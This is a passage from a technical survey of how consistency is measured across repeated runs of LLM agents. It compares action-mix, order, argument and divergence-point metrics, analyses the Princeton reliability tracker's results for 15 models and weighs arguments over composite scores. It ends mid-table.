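A single harmful action in a long run barely changes the score. If an agent takes the same 99 actions in each of five runs but also deletes a database in one of them, the divergence between that run and each of the others is 0.005, and the overall score is 0.998. Using the square root of the divergence lowers the score only to 0.97. Dangerous actions therefore need a separate, direct check.

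Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that tries different approaches may cope better with unexpected obstacles or find more efficient solutions, so a low score is not always a bad sign. Where that flexibility is welcome, they suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the overall reliability score and using it only for diagnosis.

### Comparing sets of actions

A simpler alternative ignores how often each action occurs. Bouchard and Chauhan list the distinct action types in each run, then divide the number of types that two runs share by the number that occur in either. This ratio is called the Jaccard similarity. In the five-run example, the agent used all four types in runs 1 to 4 and three of them in run 5. The four pairs that include run 5 therefore have a similarity of 3/4, the other six have a similarity of 1, and the average is 0.9.

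The set-based measure is unaffected by the extra editing and testing in run 4, but it is much more sensitive to rare actions. If the agent in the database example otherwise used four types of action, the single deletion would lower the set-based score to 0.92 but the divergence-based score only to 0.998. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, the set-based measure was often among the best of their consistency measures at predicting whether a run had succeeded, though no measure was reliable for every model and benchmark.

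*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses sets to compare failed runs with successful ones. For each task, it lists the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs, pooled across all the models tested. It then calculates the Jaccard similarity between this list and the tools used in a run. In the example, the list would contain all four action types, so run 4 would score 1 and run 5 would score 0.75. An agent that never succeeds can still get a score, as long as another model has solved the task. However, the list only describes what successful runs usually contain, and an agent may have a good reason to use a different tool.

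### Comparing two groups of runs

After a model or prompt update, a developer may want to know whether the agent's behavior has changed. Raj and colleagues offer a method that separates a change between two groups of runs from the ordinary variation within each group. A low consistency score can't show whether the behavior changed, because the agent's runs may have varied just as much before the update.

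They start by converting the divergence between two runs into a similarity:

$$k(P,Q)=e^{-\gamma\,\text{JSD}(P,Q)}.$$

A function of this kind is called a kernel. It equals 1 for runs with identical shares and falls as they diverge, and a larger value of $\gamma$ makes it fall faster. The comparison between groups *A* and *B* then uses three averages:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\bar k_{AA}+\bar k_{BB}-2\,\bar k_{AB}.$$

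The squared maximum mean discrepancy measures the difference between two groups of runs. It adds the average similarity between different runs in one group to the same average for the other group, then subtracts twice the average similarity between runs from opposite groups. If both groups come from the same pattern of behavior, runs from opposite groups are on average as similar as runs from the same group, so the result is close to zero even if the agent's runs vary a great deal.

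In the example, the three successful runs form one group and the two failed runs form the other, with $\gamma=1$. The average similarity is 1 among the successes, 0.901 between the failures and 0.925 across the groups. The result is 1 + 0.901 − 2(0.925), or about 0.05, so on average runs differ somewhat more across the groups than within them.

Five runs of one task are far too few to rule out chance, so Raj and colleagues average the result over all tasks in a benchmark and divide by its standard error to check whether it is reliably above zero. They used the test to compare runs before and after changes to a task's wording or environment, but it would work equally well for a model update. Each group needs at least two runs per task. Because this kernel uses the same shares as the consistency score, it is just as sensitive to how the researchers code the log, and it cannot detect changes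 in the order of actions or their arguments.

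## Comparing the order and content of actions

Sequential trajectory consistency depends on the order of actions, so it can distinguish runs 1 and 3 of the five-run example, which have the same mix of actions in different orders. Researchers usually measure it by counting the edits needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's.

### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. To turn SRET into RSET, you can delete the S and insert it again after the R. No single edit is enough, so the distance is 2.

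For long sequences, a program finds the minimum by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two runs. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first *i* actions of run *a* and the first *j* actions of run *b*. With $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$,

$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1\\ D(i,j-1)+1\\ D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\end{cases}$$

The three lines correspond to deleting an action, inserting one, and pairing the last two actions. The bracket is 1 if those two actions differ and 0 if they match.

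Rabanser and colleagues divide the distance by the length of the longer run, which puts it between 0 and 1. They average it over all pairs of runs and all tasks and subtract the result from 1:

$$C^s_{\text{traj}}=1-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{d_{\text{lev}}\left(a_t^{(i)},a_t^{(j)}\right)}{\max\left(|a_t^{(i)}|,|a_t^{(j)}|\right)}.$$

The table applies this to the five-run example.

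| Pairs | Edits | Length of longer run | Normalized distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 with run 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Run 3 with run 1 or 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Run 4 with run 1 or 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Run 4 with run 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Run 5 with run 1, 2 or 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Run 5 with run 4 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |

The average over the ten pairs is 0.34, so the score is 0.66. The three successful runs alone score 0.67, although their action-mix score is 1. The two scores differ even more for an agent that follows SRET in one run and ETSR in another, where it edits and tests before looking at anything. The action mix is the same in both runs, but all four positions differ, so the order score is 0.

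### Reorderings, loops and unequal lengths

The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a difference matters. Run 5 never read the file and failed, yet its distance from run 1 (0.25) is smaller than that of run 3 (0.50), which succeeded. This is because leaving out an action takes one edit, while swapping two neighboring actions takes two. A variant called the Damerau-Levenshtein distance counts a swap of neighbors as one edit, which would raise the score of the successful runs from 0.67 to 0.83.

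Some reorderings are harmless. An agent that books a hotel and then a flight may arrange the same trip as one that books the flight first. In other cases the order matters, as when an agent should ask for confirmation before it pays. Rabanser and colleagues give an intermediate example, in which a coding agent has to add input validation to a login form. It may start with the visible form, the server-side checks, or the tests. All three routes can work, but the variation makes the agent's changes harder to review and undo.

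Loops affect the order score much more than the action mix. A run that goes through SRET ten times has the same mix as a run that goes through it once, but the two differ by 36 insertions, so their order score is 1 − 36/40, or 0.1.

The order score for two runs cannot exceed the length of the shorter run divided by the length of the longer. A run of ten actions and a run of twenty score at most 0.5, even if their first ten actions are identical. The order score therefore also reflects variation in the number of steps, which resource consistency already measures.

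Unequal run lengths can severely limit the order score. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The number of steps had a coefficient of variation of 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 69% for Llama 3.1 70B. If step counts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, unequal lengths alone would keep the average order score below about 0.83 for Claude and 0.56 for Llama. It therefore helps to check run lengths before using the score to compare order specifically.

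### Why the action mix always looks more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents score much higher on action mix than on action order. They call this a "what but not when" pattern and take it as a sign of a fundamental limitation in how agents plan. But under the paper's definitions, no pair of runs can score higher on order than on mix.

To see why, suppose run *a* has *m* actions, run *b* has *n*, and *m* is at least as large as *n*. Let $p_x$ and $q_x$ be the shares of action type *x* in the two runs. The proof uses a third quantity, the total variation distance:

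$$V=\frac12\sum_x|p_x-q_x|=1-\sum_x\min(p_x,q_x).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is never larger than *V*. For a single action type, let $s=p_x+q_x$ and $u=p_x/s$. With base-2 logarithms, the type contributes $\frac{s}{2}\left[1-H(u)\right]$ to the divergence, where

$$H(u)=-u\log_2u-(1-u)\log_2(1-u),$$

and it contributes $\frac{s}{2}|2u-1|$ to *V*. The curve $H(u)$ rises from 0 at *u* = 0 to 1 at *u* = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at *u* = 1. It bends downward throughout, so it never drops below the straight lines that join these three points. That means $H(u)\ge 1-|2u-1|$, and no action type contributes more to the divergence than to *V*.

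*V*, in turn, is never larger than the normalized edit distance. Suppose the cheapest set of edits leaves *M* actions unchanged. Each of the other *m* − *M* actions in the longer run needs at least one edit, so the edit distance *d* is at least *m* − *M*. Unchanged actions come in pairs of the same type, which limits how many there can be:

$$M\le\sum_x\min(mp_x,\,nq_x)\le m\sum_x\min(p_x,q_x)=m(1-V).$$

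Therefore $d\ge m-m(1-V)=mV$. Putting the two parts together gives

$$\text{JSD}\le V\le\frac{d}{m}.$$

Subtracting from 1 reverses the inequalities, so the action-mix score is at least as high as the order score for every pair of runs. The same is true of any average over the same pairs, so only the size of the gap between the two scores is informative.

The size of the gap between the order score and the action-mix score is hard to interpret, because the two can differ even when no actions have been reordered. Suppose one run consists of ten searches and another of nine searches and one read. One substitution turns the first into the second, so the order score is 0.90. The divergence between their action mixes is 0.052, which gives an action-mix score of 0.95.

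A better way to isolate order is to count the edits that would remain if the actions in each run could be rearranged freely. This count is the length of the longer run minus the number of actions the two runs share. In the five-run example, the average normalized distance would fall from 0.34 to 0.225, so order accounts for only 0.12 of it, less than half the 0.28 gap between the two consistency scores.

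The guarantee fails if the action-mix score uses the square root of the divergence, as it does on Princeton's methodology page. In the example with ten searches, the square root of 0.052 is 0.23, so the action-mix score is 0.77, below the order score of 0.90.

This affects how to interpret Princeton University's tracker, where all 15 agents score 0.09 to 0.19 higher on action mix than on order. If the tracker uses the divergence, the action-mix score was certain to be higher. If it uses the square root, the higher score is a real finding, though differences in run length could still explain part of the gap.

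### Counting distinct sequences

A simpler measure is the number of different action sequences among an agent's runs of a task. The five-run example has four (SRET, RSET, SRETET and SET). Mehta used this count in a study where four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times at temperature 0.7. The agent had only three tools, for searching, retrieving a document and giving the final answer. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 2.3 different sequences per question, GPT-5 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2.

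Mehta also tested 20 of the questions five times each at temperature zero. Claude and Gemini repeated the same action sequence in all five runs of each question, but GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama 2.3. These tasks were short, so Claude and Gemini may be less consistent on longer ones.

The number of distinct action sequences is easy to explain but crude. Like the range of scores, it can rise but never fall as researchers add runs. For ten runs, it is 2 whether they split nine to one or five to five between two sequences, although 80% of pairs of runs match in the first case and only 44% in the second. A run that only swaps two searches also adds as much to the count as one that takes a completely different approach.

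Counting distinct action sequences is almost useless for long tasks. Suppose each action in one run has a 95% chance of matching the corresponding action in another. Two runs of four actions would be identical 81% of the time, but two runs of 50 actions only 8%. In Mehta's data, questions that took more steps tended to produce more distinct sequences, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.74 for the four models. On a coding task with dozens of steps, nearly every run is likely to produce a different sequence.

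### Comparing arguments

Two runs can call the same tools in the same order and still do different things, such as emailing different people. Yagubyan measures this with argument consistency, which compares the calls in each pair of runs at every step both runs reach. It treats each argument's name and value as one entry, divides the number of entries the two calls share by the number that appear in either, and averages the results.

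Suppose two runs each send Alice an email with the same subject but slightly different text. They share two entries, the recipient and the subject. The two versions of the text count as separate entries, making four in total, so one difference among three arguments lowers the agreement from 1 to 2/4.

If two runs make a refund call with the same customer and order number, but one refunds $20 and the other $2,000, the agreement is again 0.5. The measure gives a reworded sentence and a hundredfold overpayment the same weight. Exact matching also counts "Alice" and "alice" as different, even if the contact search ignores capitalization.

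#### Yagubyan's results

Yagubyan's 19 tasks covered data retrieval, scheduling, calculation, combinations of several tools, and deliberately vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" The temperature was 1.0, the default for most providers. Yagubyan calculated tool-order similarity with the same normalized edit distance as Rabanser and colleagues, using tool names as action types.

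| Model | Tool-order similarity | Argument consistency | Distinct sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.69 | |

Yagubyan concludes that agents reliably choose the same procedure but vary in how they fill in the details. The final replies varied even more, with fewer than 5% matching word for word.

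The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 arises partly because the argument measure compares calls by position. If one run makes an extra call at the start, every later call moves down one position, and the measure compares calls to different tools. Suppose one run looks up a contact and sends an email, while another searches the inbox first and then makes the same two calls. The tool-order similarity is 0.67 because the sequences differ by only one insertion, but the argument consistency is likely to be zero.

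Yagubyan acknowledges that argument consistency mixes the two kinds of difference. It scores any step where the tools differ as zero. When all runs have the same length, argument consistency therefore can't exceed tool-order similarity, because the number of steps with different tools is at least the edit distance. Matching calls to the same tool before comparing their arguments would give a clearer result.

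Vague requests reduced argument consistency from 0.72 to 0.52 and tool-order similarity from 0.89 to 0.79. A vague request can have several good answers, so lower consistency isn't necessarily a fault. Yagubyan infers that clarifying the task improves consistency more than changing the model, but this compares effect sizes measured on two different scales. On a common scale, vagueness explains 8% to 9% of the variance in argument consistency and the choice of model explains 8%, although the statistical evidence for the effect of vagueness is stronger. For tool order, vagueness explains about 5% of the variance and the choice of model explains 15%.

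### Where two runs first differ

The divergence point is the earliest step at which two runs take different actions. In the example, runs 1 and 3 diverge at step 1, and runs 1 and 5 diverge at step 2. Runs 1 and 4 take the same first four actions, but run 1 then ends while run 4 continues, so they diverge at step 5.

In Yagubyan's study, 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps, and the average was step 2.2. Yagubyan recommends checking an agent's first two tool calls against a reference run to catch most deviations with little overhead, though this check would miss the other 40%. The tasks were also very short, averaging 1.9 tool calls for those rated easy and only 3.0 for those rated hard, so there was little room for a late divergence.

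In Mehta's study, early divergence depended heavily on the model. Runs diverged by step 2 on 50.5% of questions for Llama but on 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. These are shares of all questions, while Yagubyan's 60% is a share of divergences, so the two are not directly comparable.

The definition of a matching action matters here too. In a separate analysis of half the questions, Mehta reports that pairs of Claude's runs agreed 74% of the time at step 2. If runs had diverged by then on only 4% to 6% of all questions, agreement should have been at least 88%, even if all of those questions were in that half. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of a match, and the stricter one may require the same search wording.

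Bouchard and Chauhan use a simpler measure, the share of runs whose first action has the same type as the first action of a reference run. All runs start from the same prompt, but by later steps they may have received different information, and a different action may be a sensible response.

#### Divergence between tokens

Bjarnason and colleagues looked for the first token after the shared prompt at which two runs differed. The table gives the median position of this token for two models in the nano-agent scaffold.

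| Model | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 32 |

Temperature zero delayed the split but did not prevent it. At either setting, runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory.

In the Django example described earlier, two runs diverged at token 94, and one succeeded while the other failed. The failed run found the correct file but later inserted the new method in a place that broke the program's syntax. Two runs are too few to determine whether the change at token 94 made that mistake more likely. Testing this would require many new continuations from each version of the sentence.

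### Why an early split may not matter

Early token divergence is almost inevitable in long runs. If two runs had a 1% chance of differing at each token, half of all pairs would diverge within 69 tokens, which is the first 0.3% of a 20,000-token trajectory. The percentage would be smaller in a longer trajectory, even if the agent were equally consistent.

Many of these splits change only the wording. For example, "Let me search" and "Let me check" can lead to the same command. Different commands can also return the same information. Bjarnason and colleagues' results suggest that early splits often have no effect on the outcome, since all five runs ended the same way on about 73% of tasks for Devstral-2 with nano-agent and 63% for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym. Those runs may have followed different strategies, but their agreement shows that an early split doesn't reliably indicate that the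 outcome will vary.

A run's first choice of tool is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed. *Capable but Unreliable* examined 515 cases in which a model both passed and failed the same task over three runs. Runs that began with a different tool from the majority succeeded 51.3% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The paper favors comparing unordered sets of tools, because measures of order added noise without improving detection.

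#### Finding the differences that matter

*SWE-Trail* (2026), a study of training data for coding agents, uses a language model to compare a successful and a failed run of the same task and identify the earliest lasting difference relevant to the outcome. The model is instructed to ignore harmless reordering, changes of wording and different ways of reading the same information. A difference counts if it changes, for example, the agent's working hypothesis, the content of its edits, how it checks its work or when it stops.

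In the 44 cases where the model located a point at which the runs split, the difference always concerned the hypothesis, the implementation or the checking. The model is given which run failed, so hindsight may influence where it places the split. To limit this, a second stage judges the actions without the outcomes or any later events.

Other methods compare what agents do in the same situation instead of at the same step number. *GraphACM* (2026) merges equivalent states from different runs into one point on a graph and compares the actions that follow. In the five-run example, after two actions, runs 1 and 3 have both searched the code and read the file. If these count as the same state, the runs differ only in their first action. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) similarly looks for the last state that a successful and a failed run of a web agent share. For most agents, the first wrong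 step after that state was usually opening the wrong item's page.

The results of these methods depend on which states researchers treat as equivalent, much as the action-mix score depends on how they label actions. Bouchard and Chauhan avoid this by asking a language model to read two complete trajectories and judge whether they reached the same outcome. Two runs then count as consistent if they differ only by a harmless change of order, but also if one took a risky shortcut that happened to reach the same outcome.

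Runs can also differ in important ways that the list of actions doesn't show. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) located the decisive step in 47 failed runs. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The decisive step was a read in 81% of cases, only slightly more than the 75% of all steps that were reads. The paper suggests that the agent often had the right information but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The exact positions are uncertain, because repeating the analysis on ten runs with a larger budget gave a position within three steps of the original in only six.

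*Capable but Unreliable* found that successful and failed runs diverged later, with no detectable difference in the tools they used until three quarters of the way through. The two papers studied different tasks, but their results are compatible. An agent that misreads a file may keep using the expected tools, so its list of actions looks normal until the consequences of the mistake appear.

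## Combined consistency scores and the Princeton measurements of 15 models

Each of the preceding measures describes one way an agent's runs can differ. Rabanser and colleagues applied all of them to the same agents and averaged the results into a single consistency score. Their first preprint, from February 2026, covered 14 models, and the final version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15.

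### How the study worked

The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Princeton University's tracker, which publishes the scores, had no newer entries as of November 2026, so the results don't cover Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which Li and colleagues tested on Thinkingbox.

Each agent attempted GAIA's 165 validation questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The researchers left out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them, such as wrong expected answers or ambiguous instructions. Removing these tasks raised accuracy but did not reliably raise consistency. This makes sense because an agent still counts as consistent if it is marked wrong every time due to a faulty answer key.

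The study used one scaffold per benchmark. On τ-bench, the scaffold only gave the model the airline's tools. On GAIA, the model alternated between reasoning and acting, with tools for browsing, running code and handling files. Rabanser and colleagues caution that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different results, and they plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at their default settings. Some of the difference between reasoning models and the others may therefore come from sampling. The researchers also note that their results may overestimate the consistency of agents that need a higher temperature to perform well.

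The paper specifies five runs per task, but some of the tracker's τ-bench figures fit three runs per task. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 passes in 78 runs (three for each of the 26 tasks), and no whole number of passes in 130 runs (five for each task) gives that percentage. Its outcome consistency of 0.829 is also what three runs per task would produce if five of the tasks had mixed results. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku fit three runs in the same way.

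### What the scores show

The table gives the average scores of the 15 agents. The GAIA column comes from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The tracker's overall scores are averages of the two benchmarks, so the τ-bench column is calculated from the overall and GAIA scores.

| Consistency measure | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Action mix | 0.83 | 0.84 |
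| Action order | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Resources | 0.67 | 0.82 |

With five runs per task, an outcome consistency of 0.74 means that about 84% of pairs of runs agree on pass or fail. On GAIA, the agents score lower on action order and resources than on outcome consistency, although Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency the most challenging measure on both benchmarks. That description probably dates from the preprint, whose formula gave much lower outcome scores.

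The benchmarks differ most in how consistent resource use is. The average scores correspond to a coefficient of variation of about 0.4 on GAIA and 0.2 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to GAIA's open-ended tasks, since web pages and external tools can change how many steps an agent needs. On both benchmarks, the action mix is more consistent than the action order, but the definitions may guarantee this, as the previous section showed.

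Individual models can score quite differently on the two benchmarks. The τ-bench rows below come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5*, *GPT-5.2* and *Claude 3 Haiku* pages.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome | Action mix | Action order | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
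| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

GPT-5.5 was almost twice as accurate as GPT-5.2 on GAIA, but its outcome consistency was only 0.02 higher. This fits the study's main conclusion that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. The τ-bench differences in outcome consistency are too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven, so each model differs from the next by only one task.

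#### Model size and task difficulty

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Results for the three models above give mixed support for the finding, although the models come from two companies. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every consistency measure on GAIA but did worse on all of them on τ-bench.

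Low accuracy is another possible explanation. Claude 3 Haiku ties with three other agents for the highest outcome consistency of the 15 on GAIA, at 0.84, but it passed only 12.9% of its runs, while the other three passed 69% to 79%. Accuracy that low guarantees a consistency score of at least 0.55, compared with 0.14 to 0.34 for the other three. The intraclass correlation, which has no such lower limit, is about 0.64 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.76 to 0.81 for the other three, before any correction for the small number of runs.

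On GAIA, outcome consistency usually rose or fell steadily across the three difficulty levels, depending on the model. The researchers had not expected this, because one might expect agents to always solve the easy tasks and always fail the hard ones, which would make consistency lowest at the medium level.

Accuracy can explain this too. If an agent fails most of its runs even on easy tasks, harder tasks bring it closer to failing every run, so its outcomes agree more. If it passes most of its runs on easy tasks, harder tasks can bring it closer to an even split, so its outcomes agree less. Mustahsan and colleagues' GAIA results follow this pattern, with outcome consistency rising with difficulty for GPT-4o and falling for GPT-5.

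Most models used resources less consistently on harder tasks. Claude and Gemini models also took far more actions on these tasks, which Rabanser and colleagues describe as a "try harder" strategy.

### Comparing the results with the first preprint

The preprint's outcome scores are not comparable with the final ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75% in *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint. These figures came from the earlier formula, so they are the shares of tasks on which all runs had the same outcome.

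For example, an older version of Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page gives an outcome consistency of 0.538 on τ-bench, or 14 of 26 tasks. Over five runs, the corrected formula would give each of the other 12 tasks a score of 0.04 or 0.36, raising the overall score to between 0.56 and 0.70. The old score on Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page is 0.423, or 11 of 26 tasks, and would rise to between 0.45 and 0.63.

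Using three runs instead of five would raise scores further, because the upward bias described earlier is larger with fewer runs.

The GAIA set-up changed as well. The Princeton researchers found that agents could get the correct answers from a file in their working directory or from online copies of the benchmark, and that file paths revealed the benchmark's name. An agent that looks up the answer every time appears accurate and consistent. A missing software component had also made agents fail every task with an Excel file, and failing a task every time counts as perfect outcome consistency. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version. A model's scores may therefore differ between the two versions even if its behavior did not change, so trends over time are only meaningful within one version.

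### How the combined score works

Rabanser and colleagues give outcome, trajectory and resource consistency equal weight:

$$R_{\text{con}}=\frac13\left(C_{\text{out}}+\frac{C^d_{\text{traj}}+C^s_{\text{traj}}}{2}+C_{\text{res}}\right).$$

They first average the two trajectory measures, action mix and action order, so that trajectory consistency doesn't count twice as much just because it has two measures. Each measure therefore has a weight of one sixth.

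In the five-run example, outcome consistency is 0.04, the two trajectory scores are 0.94 and 0.66, which average 0.80, and resource consistency, based on tokens, is 0.59. The combined score is (0.04 + 0.80 + 0.59)/3, or 0.48. If the trajectory and resource scores include only the successful runs, the combined score rises to 0.59. A combined score therefore depends on how each of its parts is defined.

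#### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a company is choosing between two agents that both pass 80% of their runs. One always passes the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest, but its methods and costs vary widely from run to run. The other works in nearly the same way and at nearly the same cost on every run, but has an 80% chance of passing any given task.

| | Fixed-outcome agent | Fixed-routine agent |
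|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Action mix | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Action order | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Resource consistency | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Combined score | 0.70 | 0.70 |

As with the steady and erratic agents described earlier, the right choice depends on whether anyone can check the results. The fixed-outcome agent is better for issuing refunds without supervision, while the fixed-routine agent is better for writing code that a dependable test will check. The fixed-routine agent's predictable costs also make it easy to budget for repeated attempts.

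Different weights would also break the tie. If outcome consistency counted for half the score and the other two parts for a quarter each, the fixed-outcome agent would score 0.78 and the fixed-routine agent 0.62.

In a milder, real case from the tracker, two agents both have a combined score of 0.77, but one scores 0.85 on outcome consistency and 0.63 on action order, while the other scores 0.69 and 0.77.

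### The debate over the weights

Rabanser and colleagues present equal weights as a default and advise users to look at the individual measures that matter for their application. They consider trajectory consistency more important where someone must audit how the agent reached its result, and less important for creative work.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research, strongly recommended the preprint but criticized it for giving no principled way to choose weights. The reviewer suggested a guide linking the weights to features of the application, such as whether actions are reversible and whether a person supervises the agent. The reviewer also noted that GAIA and τ-bench are general-purpose benchmarks, and that the study did not vary the scaffold, through which companies mostly improve reliability, for instance by adding retries and human checkpoints.

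The reviewer also asked whether the measures overlap, which would make an average count the same property more than once. Within the consistency score, trajectory and resource consistency do overlap, with a correlation of 0.74 across the tracker's 15 agents. One likely reason is that runs of unequal length lower both the action-order score and the resource score. Outcome consistency is only weakly related to either, with correlations of −0.14 for trajectory and 0.35 for resources.

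Outcome consistency influences the ranking more than either of the other two parts, even though all three have equal weights. It varies more between agents, so it accounts for nearly half of the variance in the combined scores.

#### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections to measuring reliability separately from accuracy. One is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They agree only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and they expect new benchmarks to keep getting harder as agents improve. In their blog post, they estimate that for high-stakes work without supervision, accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there.

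They also acknowledge that reliability may still be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy. If their overall reliability score kept rising at the same rate, agents would be fully reliable within three years. They think this is unlikely because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

Newer results support the claim that consistency and accuracy are separate, and suggest that consistency can improve quickly. On Thinkingbox, GPT-5.4 had mixed results on 334 of 507 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on 129, even though GPT-6 Astra was less accurate overall. This comparison covers only one pair of models on one benchmark.

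#### Whether consistency is always desirable

The other objection is that some applications benefit from variety. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, while an agent in an automated software pipeline should treat identical inputs identically. Training may also require agents to explore different strategies. They respond that users can change the weights or leave out any measure that doesn't suit their application, as they suggest for trajectory consistency. In the blog post, they suggest that agents could explore during development and follow a fixed plan once deployed.

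This answer works for the individual measures but weakens the case for a single ranking. The tracker has to use one set of weights, so its ranking may be wrong for anyone whose application needs different weights.

### A profile without a combined score

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from that fall, proposes a standard record of the evidence that a bank's agent is reliable. Hsu formerly headed the US national bank regulator as Acting Comptroller of the Currency, and several other contributors work at MLCommons, a nonprofit. The draft recommends repeated runs and takes many of its measures, including consistency, from Rabanser and colleagues, but it reports each measure separately and rejects a composite score.

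The profile uses floors instead of weights. Floors are minimum results that the evaluators set before the runs begin. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average performance. The proposal also rates the strength of the evidence on each of four aspects of a deployment: how independently the agent acts, where it operates, what actions it may take and which controls contain it. The overall rating is the lowest of the four, so strong evidence on one aspect can't make up for weak evidence on another.

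Each profile covers a specific deployment, including the model version, scaffold, tools and access rights, and a significant change to any of these can invalidate it. The Princeton scores describe models in a research scaffold, so a bank could use them to decide which models to test but would still have to test its own agent.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but severe failures. They recommend that organizations set minimum consistency levels before deploying an agent.

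Minimum scores would give the company in the earlier example a clear basis for its decision. A minimum outcome consistency of 0.9 would rule out the fixed-routine agent for refunds, and a minimum resource consistency of 0.8 would rule out the fixed-outcome agent for work with a tight budget. But an agent that always fails would also meet the minimum for outcome consistency, so the company would need a separate minimum for task success. It would also need to fix the number of runs, since an agent could meet the outcome minimum more easily if it were tested fewer times.

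## Whether consistent behaviour is correct behaviour

People who use an agent often can't check its result, but they can run it again and see whether it gives the same answer or takes the same actions. If agreement between runs indicated correctness, it could replace a grader. The usual argument that it does is that a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so correct runs should agree with each other more often than incorrect runs do.

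How reliably agreement between runs indicates a correct answer depends on how the agent's mistakes are distributed. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 60% of the time, so three independent runs are all correct 21.6% of the time. If its mistakes are split evenly among four wrong answers, three runs agree on a wrong answer only 0.4% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right 98% of the time. If it always makes the same mistake, three runs agree on that mistake 6.4% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right 77% of the time. If it gives that wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, a unanimous answer is right only 23% of the time, and you can't tell from the runs alone which of these cases applies.

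### Accuracy and the number of action sequences

Mehta tested the claim with the HotpotQA runs described earlier, in which four models each answered 200 questions ten times. The table compares questions where a model's ten runs produced at most two different action sequences with questions where they produced four or more.

| Model | Accuracy, at most two sequences | Accuracy, four or more | Questions in each group |
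|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 122 and 66 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 141 and 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 155 and 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 61 and 104 |

All four models were more accurate on questions where their actions varied less, but differences in difficulty could explain this. An agent may answer an easy question correctly by the same short route each time. Mehta therefore sorted the questions by the share of all four models' runs that answered them correctly. This gave 132 easy questions (at least 80%), 32 medium ones and 36 hard ones (below 40%). The next table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on consistent questions than on inconsistent ones of similar difficulty.

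| Questions | Gemini | GPT-5 | Claude | Llama |
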